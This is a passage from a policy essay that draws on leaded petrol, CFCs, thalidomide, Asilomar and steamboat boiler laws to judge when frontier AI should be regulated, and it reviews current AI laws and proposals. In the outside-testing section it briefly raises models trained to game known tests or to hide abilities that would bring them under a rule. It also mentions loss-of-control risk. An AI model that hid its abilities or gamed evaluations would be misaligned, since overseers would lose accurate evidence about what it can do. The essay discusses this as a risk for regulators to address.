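A technology can also become hard to change when no rule exists. TCP/IP won without legal protection, but its designers had provided too few addresses for a worldwide network. In 1992 several of the internet's leaders proposed fixing this with a protocol from OSI. Engineers rejected the idea and removed the leaders. The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, yet it carried only about 1% of traffic in 2013, according to Russell. The old addresses stayed in use without any law or company requiring them, because thousands of networks had built around them and each gained little by switching before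 the others.

An unregulated product can also become harder to restrict as more people come to depend on it and defend it. In 1925 one company's board could halt sales of leaded petrol across the United States. Fifty years later, removing the lead meant re-equipping refineries and waiting for drivers to replace their cars. European governments resisted limits on CFCs partly to protect manufacturers that had grown large while CFCs were unregulated.

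This kind of lock-in can grow quickly. At the growth rates of the 1960s and early 1970s, a ten-year delay would have multiplied yearly production of the two main CFCs by three to five. The difficulty of lifting a mistaken rule usually grows more slowly, because a restriction does not attract new customers every year. It can still grow if firms keep investing in equipment to comply, or if the rule protects a growing industry.

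### What made rules easy or hard to reverse

| Rule or legal risk | Change | What happened afterwards | Main influence on reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOSIP | Ended in 1995, after less than five years | Agencies could buy the protocols many already used | The rival had stayed in use |
| Encryption export limits | Mostly lifted by 2000 | Weak modes remained common until 2015 | Nobody had to remove them |
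| Suppliers' liability for implants | Exemption in 1998, after eight years | Patenting recovered four to five years later | Suppliers had left the market |
| Red flag law | Relaxed in 1878, lifted for light vehicles in 1896 | A British car industry grew quickly | Older industries benefited from the law |
| 1962 drug law | Still in force | Faster reviews since the 1990s | Many people value proof that drugs work |

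The authority to repeal a rule helps undo its damage, but it isn't enough on its own. The Commerce Secretary could end GOSIP with a notice, while implant suppliers needed an act of Congress. But even if Congress had acted in 1991, companies that had already left would have needed a reason to return. The internet didn't have to recover in this way, because engineers had kept using and improving TCP/IP while the government recommended other protocols.

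A rule is easier to reverse if it lets the restricted technology continue on a limited scale, through waivers, trials or research exemptions. Limited use also produces evidence about whether the rule is necessary. Such exceptions are less suitable when a single trial could cause all the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

Repeal also needs to cover whatever people built to comply. The regulation of January 2000 allowed companies to export strong encryption but did not require anyone to retire the weak modes. Setting a date to switch them off would have taken little effort and could have closed most of the gap long before researchers found it.

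## What the four cases leave out: false alarms and rules that came in time

People remember the four cases because harm followed, and mostly forget the warnings that turned out to be wrong and the dangers that a rule removed before they hurt anyone. Because of this selection bias, the cases can't show how often early warnings are right, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to act on a new warning.

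### How looking only at disasters misleads

Suppose scientists give 100 early warnings about new technologies, and 20 of them are right. The government adopts a rule after every warning. Each real danger would do 5 units of harm, and the rules prevent that harm in half of the 20 cases. Each of the 100 rules also does 1 unit of harm itself. The rules then prevent 50 units of harm and cause 100, so the government would have done better to ignore every warning.

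A historian who studied only the 20 true dangers would conclude the opposite, because those 20 rules cost 20 units and prevented 50 units of harm. The table shows the net benefit for different amounts of harm.

| Harm from each true danger | Net benefit, counting only the 20 true dangers | Net benefit, counting all 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −80 |
| 5 | +30 | −50 |
| 10 | +80 | 0 |
| 50 | +480 | +400 |

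Acting on every warning is worthwhile only if a true danger does more than 10 times as much harm as a rule costs. To a historian who looked only at the disasters, it would seem worthwhile at anything above 2 times. The historian would be wrong between 2 and 10 times and right above 10, so selection bias matters less when the possible harm is enormous.

The break-even figure depends on how often warnings are right. It falls from 10 to 4 if half of them are right, and rises to 40 if only 5% are. It also falls to 4 if officials lift each mistaken rule after it has done a quarter of its expected damage, which is another argument for adjustable rules.

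Opponents of early rules can make the reverse mistake. In the example, no harm follows 90 of the 100 rules. Ten of those 90 rules prevented harm and the other 80 were false alarms, but a critic could call all 90 false alarms because the outcomes look the same.

Officials expected the benefits of the 1986 American limit on lead in petrol to be about 3 times its cost, or about 11 times if the effects on blood pressure were included. If only one in five such warnings were right, the country would pay for five limits to get the benefits of one, which would be worthwhile only if the blood pressure benefits were real.

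### Counting false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made the main attempt to count false alarms, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as real false alarms. Hansen and Tickner updated the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume.

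A case qualified only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The 88 cases divide as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
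| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Many of the critics' examples of false alarms were poor, including ozone depletion, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But a real risk can still be too small to justify a rule. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. That damage alone doesn't show whether the controls were worth their cost. They also class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators consider it safe for most people.

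In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the 2007 study counted many uncertain risks as real. For example, it used an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox argues that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone can try.

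The second test has a deeper problem, because a ban can prevent people from gathering evidence that a technology is safe. Saccharin stayed on sale in the United States with a warning label, and scientists had done more than 400 toxicology studies of irradiated food by 1982, so evidence of safety could build up for both. If a ban ends use and research, the product is likely to stay in the undecided group. The test also requires more certainty than the Agency asks of regulators. The Agency wants them to act on reasonable grounds for concern, but a case counts as a false alarm only when scientists are fairly sure there was no danger. If all 32 undecided cases were harmless, and governments had restricted every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

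The 88 cases are ones that critics chose to complain about, mostly in four publications, and nobody has listed all early warnings to compare them with. Neither 4 out of 88 nor 36 out of 88 is therefore the share of early warnings that prove false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count supports a narrower conclusion, that critics have documented far fewer false alarms than they claim.

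Two of the four accepted cases did not restrict a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to be as bad as the year before. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at one army base. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and they stopped the programme.

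The swine flu decision is still useful evidence about timing. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Others thought distributing the vaccine would take too long if they waited for that sign. If distribution could have been quick enough, storing the vaccine would have kept most of the benefit of early action. It would also have spared people the side effects.

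### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. Many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 5,000 affected children were born in West Germany. The usual figure for affected children in the United States is 17, though this is probably an undercount.

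West Germany had no system for checking a drug's safety before sale. The United States began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration. She kept asking for more evidence, first because the studies were weak and then because British doctors had reported nerve damage. In May 1961 she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

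Canada helps separate the effect of the law from the effect of the reviewer. It also reviewed new drugs before sale, but it approved Merrell's application within a few months, and more than 100 affected children were born there. East Germany's expert committee refused the drug. A review system therefore made refusal possible but did not guarantee it. The American law favoured approval, since a company could start selling after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. With a reviewer less stubborn than Kelsey, the United States would probably have seen harm at a rate similar to Canada's in a population ten times as large, which suggests that Kelsey and the law together spared over 1,000 children.

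The law also had a gap that let Merrell hand out the drug for "investigation" without approval, and the company sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. Some of the 17 American cases came from those tablets.

The review worked although nobody who wrote the 1938 law had birth defects in mind. A general duty to show safety can catch a danger that lawmakers did not foresee, if somebody examines the evidence closely. Research on the stricter 1962 law suggests that such a duty also delays good drugs. Americans know what the review prevented only because thalidomide caused a disaster in other countries, and if those countries had refused it too, Kelsey might have seemed merely slow.

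### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments.

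The National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strict controls. Like the government's purchasing rules for computers, these conditions were not strictly an early rule. They were easy to enforce because most of the laboratories depended on the same funder.

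The limits probably prevented little or no harm. Researchers tested one of the main fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. After the NIH relaxed its rules, laboratories did huge numbers of the once-restricted experiments without causing the feared epidemics. Because the limits were temporary, there is much better evidence of a false alarm here than in most of Hansen and Tickner's cases.

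The rules did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the experiment required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. Genentech succeeded that year with synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover, and its insulin reached patients in 1982. The rules may have delayed some research by a year or two, but the United States still developed a large biotechnology industry. A precaution that causes so short a delay can be worth taking even if the warning is much more likely to be wrong than right.

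### Steamboats

Steam engines were a general-purpose technology, and their boilers killed people for decades before governments regulated them effectively. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and other states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws did almost nothing because they covered only travel within each state.

Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but did not say what they should look for. Their only pay for the job was the $5 that the boat's owner gave them for each visit. Under a much stronger law in 1852, the federal government paid the inspectors, who licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half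 times its working pressure.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of the paper's yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 2.3 | 22 |
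| 1839–1843, after it | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–1857, after it | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1858–1860 | 0.2 | 4 |

Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found a clear effect of the 1852 law but no detectable effect of the 1838 law. A simple before-and-after comparison, which ignores the trend, makes both laws look successful.

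They also projected how many explosions there would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. Multiplying their projected rates by the distance travelled gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. If each explosion had killed 13 people, the average for the preceding five years, the law would have saved about 1,100 lives. The gap narrowed from 77% fewer explosions than projected in 1853 to 42% fewer in 1860. On the projected trend, boats would not have become as safe as they actually were in 1853 until about 1864, so the law brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade.

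Better technology could explain part of this effect. Explosions usually happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, many boats installed a pump that kept running. Better water gauges and stronger boiler ends came into use at about the same time, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. Langlois and colleagues also tested for a break in other years. A break in 1848 or 1850 did not fit the figures, and breaks in 1854 and 1856 fitted less well than one in 1852. These results support the law as a cause but can't rule out equipment that spread in the same few years.

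The law also had limits. Explosions caused only 80 of the 474 steamboat deaths that an inspector reported to Scientific American for most of 1860, and about 300 people died in a single collision. When the Treasury introduced a disputed safety device under the law, working engineers responded with what *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats as a revolt. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana* exploded and burned, killing more than 1,500 people, probably more than the law had saved by 1860.

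### Factory boilers

In Britain, recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose and then fell without compulsory inspection. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how private inspection companies lobbied against state inspection of factory boilers. Recorded deaths rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, faster than the use of steam power. They then fell from about 71 a year to about 51 in 1878–1881, although factories were using far more steam. Parliament did not act until 1882, and then only required owners to report explosions and let officials investigate them.

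Bartrip suggests several causes, including steel boilers, better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries. So boilers became safer without state inspection, but only after deaths had been rising for decades. An earlier rule could have saved lives during those decades, even if technology would eventually have solved much of the problem.

The United States also left most factory boilers unregulated, and more people died there. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Britain probably had at least as many boilers in use, but explosions there killed 71 people that year. Neither country had national inspection of factory boilers, so a gap this large must have had other causes.

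After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts wrote detailed rules for boilers and published them in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a model code in 1915, and most states later made it law, according to the society's history *140 Years and Counting*. Some manufacturers fought it. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

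Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but over the same decades electric motors were replacing steam engines in factories, and steelmaking and welding were improving. States adopted the code at different times, which would make a good natural experiment if there were reliable counts of explosions in each state. Without those counts, nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the code.

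Some evidence suggests that the code cost manufacturers little. Before it, a manufacturer had to meet different rules in different states. The California Department of Industrial Relations reports that the state's largest boiler maker built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the ten years before, and at 30% lower cost. Western manufacturers had feared that eastern firms would take over their market, but this company's output grew. One company's experience can't establish that the code caused the saving.

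## What the evidence implies for the timing of frontier AI rules

Lawmakers considering rules for frontier AI often argue from older technologies because they have only the four years since ChatGPT appeared to study, and no disaster to learn from. The engineers who wrote the American boiler code, by contrast, could study decades of explosions. The table compares frontier AI with the four cases on seven features that affect when to introduce a rule.

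| Question | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Antibiotics | Internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could experts foresee the harm? | Poisoning yes, lower IQ no | Not before 1974 | Yes | Data misuse yes, effects on teenagers no | Cyberattacks yes, loss of control only in outline |
| How fast did it grow? | Use of the additive doubled about every 3 years, 1926–1956 | Production doubled every 4–6 years, 1960–1974 | Resistance could become common within a decade | Connected computers doubled about every year in the 1990s | The length of task a model can finish doubles about every 3.6 months |
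| Is the harm reversible? | The air clears, brain damage remains | Yes, over decades | Sometimes | Rarely, once data leaks | Partly for hosted models, hardly for downloaded ones |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Often on farms, rarely for patients | No | No, but older models can do much of the work |
| How many must obey? | One seller in 1925 | A few manufacturers | Millions of prescribers, patients and farmers | Thousands of networks and firms | A few developers, but over a billion users |
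| Could rivals abroad undercut a rule? | Hardly | Yes | Partly, because resistance crosses borders | Yes | Yes |
| How do people learn about the harm? | Mostly research | Mostly research | Research and use | Mostly use | Tests for abilities, use for social effects |

### Foresight and learning

Cyberattacks are among the easier dangers to foresee, because researchers can test for them without hurting anyone. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group.

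Even so, this is a much better warning than health officials had in 1925, when Howell's committee looked for injuries before most of the exposure had happened. A test can reveal an ability before many people use it, but it can't show how much harm will follow, because that depends on who gets access to the model and how well defenders use similar ones.

Loss of human control over AI is harder to judge. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Those employees know the models better than anyone else, but outsiders can't easily check their reasons. Casper and colleagues described this problem, in which regulators depend on evidence that the companies control.

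Holding a model back for a few months need not stop testers from learning about its abilities, because they can study it while nobody else is using it. But effects on jobs, schools or friendships appear only with use, as they did with social media.

Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* argues that evidence of those effects, such as figures on jobs or economic growth, would arrive too late to guide a rule. AI systems could stay slightly too weak to change much for many months, and then a small improvement could make them far more useful or dangerous. Leicht doesn't think investment gives a reliable early signal either, because the same chips can run many kinds of AI. Nobody watching where companies put their chips could have predicted the switch to reasoning models, which use far more computing power while they work on an answer.

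### Growth and reversibility

The evaluator METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth in a year and 32-fold growth in 18 months. Task length does not measure harm, and a model that can do 20-hour tasks is not 20 times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. But this growth suggests that a delay of a given length matters much more for AI than it did for lead, where a permanent ban in 1930 would have worked nearly as well as one in 1925.

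Fast growth is a reason to act early, but also to keep technical details out of the statute, because a rule based on today's models will soon be out of date.

Whether harm can be reversed depends mainly on who holds the model. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded or that thieves have copied. The type of harm also matters; programmers can fix a software flaw, but a permanent loss of control would leave no later chance to act. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, sectors that can't switch back should adopt a new technology last, so the case for restraint is stronger for releasing an AI model's files than for offering the model through a website.

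### Who would have to obey

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in how few companies make it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. With so few companies, a regulator could keep staff at every leading developer.

Using AI is more like using antibiotics. Over a billion people decide what to ask for, and they would evade a rule about their requests just as people evade prescription laws. Downloadable models are even harder to regulate because users can remove the safeguards. The history of CFCs is therefore a fair guide to rules for training and releasing the largest models, but a poor guide to rules for how people use them.

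No other technology does what AI does, so people would lose far more from a ban on AI than from a ban on CFC sprays. They would lose less from a rule that only delays the next model, because they could keep using the current one, as American motorists kept using ordinary petrol while sales of Ethyl leaded petrol were suspended.

Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle to AI rules than it was to CFC rules. European spray cans offset part of the benefit of the American ban, but no government feared that a rival would gain power over it by making more of them. The best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. An American delay of two or three months might fit within that lead, but one of several years would not. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. American limits on exports of advanced chips could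 play a similar role, though only while China can't make enough good chips of its own.

### How the first AI laws have aged

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single intended use because it could write poems, code or legal advice. Lawmakers then added duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest for those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

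According to Leicht, that addition soon became outdated too, because developers began to improve models by giving them more computing power after training. A threshold for training doesn't measure that computing power, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 Parliament and the member governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The main part of the original proposal will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission published it.

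This record supports both sides. The Act aimed at the wrong target at first, and its high-risk rules, like the American mandate for OSI networks, depended on unfinished standards. But lawmakers were able to change it twice before the damage could grow, although companies that prepared for the original date can't recover what they spent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required risk assessments and a shutdown capability for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024, the two thresholds covered roughly the same models. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security expected the cost of 10²⁶ calculations to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, about 28% a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations would have become too cheap for the law to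 cover after about 16 months. By 2029, $100 million would have paid for more than three times as many calculations.

Claude 3.7 was close to the frontier when Anthropic released it in early 2025, but it would have met neither condition. Anthropic trained it with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ calculations for a few tens of millions of dollars. An early draft of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but lawmakers removed that clause under political pressure. The final bill let a state agency change the number of calculations starting in 2027, but not the $100 million.

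Later state laws require much less. The table lists the main duties they place on large developers. It draws on the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 account of the Illinois law and The Paypers' November 2026 article on New York's.

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
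| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Registration open, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold stays effective longer than SB 1047's training-cost threshold, because developers remain covered when training becomes cheaper. But a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet could train a very capable model and remain exempt from these duties. Although SB 53 also keeps a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, covering the wrong model does less harm there because it only adds some paperwork.

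No one has yet reliably measured how any of these laws has affected harm or innovation. Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have much effect, and even that has been for less than a year. The laws' effects will also be hard to study. The same few companies sell the same models in every state, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group for California, and the catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent are too rare for their frequency to show whether the laws work. Researchers could at least check whether companies report incidents that would otherwise have stayed private.

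### The proposals in December 2026

Since the summer, much of the pressure for binding rules has come from people inside the AI companies. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September asks the developers to negotiate a shared pace that outsiders can verify. It proposes this in addition to laws, on the grounds that AI may move faster than governments.

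The White House accord followed later that month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding and reports that on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that standards for control and reviews by company boards are due in January.

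Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that developers need to slow down. The essay proposes five elements for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, sets out the details:

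- Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only when it releases one.
- Tests by a government agency or by testers it licenses, with power to block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators who work within the company, as bank examiners do.
- A waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors.
- Limits on capability that rise only when safety and security measures keep up.

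Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that they named no enforcer and no waiting period.

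Congress has moved slowly. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The content of the bills has changed much faster. In June, a bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, was meant to set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

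*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

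Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months. The chance of any bill passing may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump, who would have to sign it, has dismissed calls for regulation, so politics may again be the main obstacle, as it was in 1925, 1977 and 1990.

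### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while small companies that adapt models for particular businesses cannot. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he had already described the alarm about AI as a ploy for the major companies.

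History gives some support to Sacks's objection. The GDPR strengthened Google and Facebook at first, and coach and railway companies lobbied for the red flag law. The usual answer is to exempt small firms, as the state laws do. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and change, so a law that fully met Sacks's objection would leave some of the risk unregulated.

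Anthropic has a commercial interest in a law that binds everyone. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and Anthropic has had public shareholders to answer to since November. It would lose much less if every rival had to wait too. But a company that feared an accident would want the same law as one that only wanted to protect its position, so the request is weak evidence of either motive.

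The opponents have interests too. Startups and their investors would gain from lighter rules, and chipmakers would lose sales if the government limited computing power. Parekh notes that Amodei now prefers limits on capability, which would not directly reduce demand for chips, over limits on computing power.

A better test is which parts of a proposal are worked out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave much more detail on how they would override state laws than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let Congress override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, which is less convenient for a company that wants a single, lenient rule.

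### Disclosure and incident reports

The evidence for adopting rules early is strongest for duties to keep and share records. The experts who allowed more lead in petrol in 1959 lacked figures that nobody had collected since 1926, and by then it was too late to collect them. Waiting creates the same problem for AI, since a company that doesn't record how its model misbehaved in 2026 may be unable to reconstruct what happened in 2030.

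These rules are also the easiest to undo and delay AI the least. Their direct effect on harm is probably small, judging by laws on data breaches, which cut the identity theft that breaches cause by about 6%. The main reason to adopt them is that they help governments decide on other rules. Leicht thinks it is too soon for comprehensive regulation but supports these rules for this reason and because they don't depend on how the technology develops.

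Frontier AI rules should cover models that companies use only internally. A law that applied only to released models would not have required anyone to report the attack on encryption standards that unreleased Claude models found.

Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 as a first step and wrote in June 2026 that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. The history suggests this sequence is sensible but doesn't show how long the first step should last. Congress told the FDA in the late 1970s to wait for more research on antibiotics in animal feed, and the wait lasted forty years.

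### Outside testing

Who pays the inspector appears to matter a great deal. The American steamboat law of 1838, which had boat owners pay the inspectors, had no detectable effect on explosions, while the 1852 law, which had the federal government pay them, probably prevented many. The auditors that AI companies are to hire by the end of December are closer to the inspectors of 1838. To deal with this, Anthropic proposed in June that evaluators be rated and assigned to companies, so that no company could shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder.

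The second danger is testing for the wrong thing, as the Orange Book did when it concentrated on spies. Developers could also train a model to do well on a known test or to hide an ability that would bring it under a rule. A law can reduce this risk if it requires testing but lets an expert agency change the tests.

People lose few benefits when testing takes only a few weeks, so it can begin while the tests are still imperfect. Using the results to block a model is riskier, because a bad test would then keep a useful product from people who need it.

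### Licensing

The record on licences is mixed. The review that kept thalidomide off the American market caught a danger that lawmakers had not foreseen. That is the best historical argument for licensing AI, where lawmakers can't list all the dangers in advance. But the result depended on a stubborn reviewer, and the stricter law of 1962 probably deprived patients of many useful medicines.

The losses from a delay could be large for AI as well, since its supporters expect it to speed up medical research. If more capable AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay for licensing would lead to 500,000 deaths. Licensing would still save more lives than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 16,000, since extinction would kill 8 billion people. Someone who expects no reduction, or who thinks the delay would help a more reckless rival, should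 still oppose licensing.

A licensing agency also needs a standard to apply. Drug reviewers compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but there is no equally good method for deciding whether an AI model is safe. Without one, the agency would tend to approve everything, as the early steamboat inspectors may have done, or to refuse licenses without being able to explain why. It could start with the few dangers that testers can already measure, such as cyberattacks, and add others as tests improve. The long delay of Golden Rice in the Philippines and India is a reason to set a time limit for each decision.

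### Speed limits

No past government has limited how fast a technology could improve itself, so the evidence on such limits is mostly theoretical. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is the closest model, but it assumes the regulator can measure a technology's scale.

The proposed waiting period is milder than it sounds, because the developer can keep using its older models for research. If a new model would make research 20% faster, the developer would lose about 15 days of progress during a 75-day wait and about 3 days during a 14-day wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, the developer would lose a full 75 days of progress during the 75-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to its own improvement, and it automatically becomes stricter as that contribution grows. Its weakness is that somebody must decide what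 counts as a much stronger model and check that the developer isn't using it.

How a developer uses the time also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and builds AI better than top human experts in 18 months. If this plan carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability work lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

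So requiring more safety research could achieve nearly as much as slowing down, at least in this example. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but people also spend longer with each risky model before safer methods are ready. The comparison changes when capability research takes more than about 64% of the computing power, because cutting it then delays progress less. Gan cites one developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of computing spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. For such a company, slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to fund safety work. The 75% starting chance is an assumption, not a forecast. If the starting chance is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%.

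The case for adopting a speed limit early therefore depends on how dangerous the period of rapid self-improvement would be. It is stronger for a short wait that Congress can lengthen or drop than for a fixed ceiling on capability. The limits on DNA experiments after the Asilomar meeting are encouraging because officials relaxed them within a few years and the field recovered. But those limits were easy to enforce because most of the laboratories doing the experiments depended on one funder, and no single funder has that much control over AI developers.

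### Harms without a precedent

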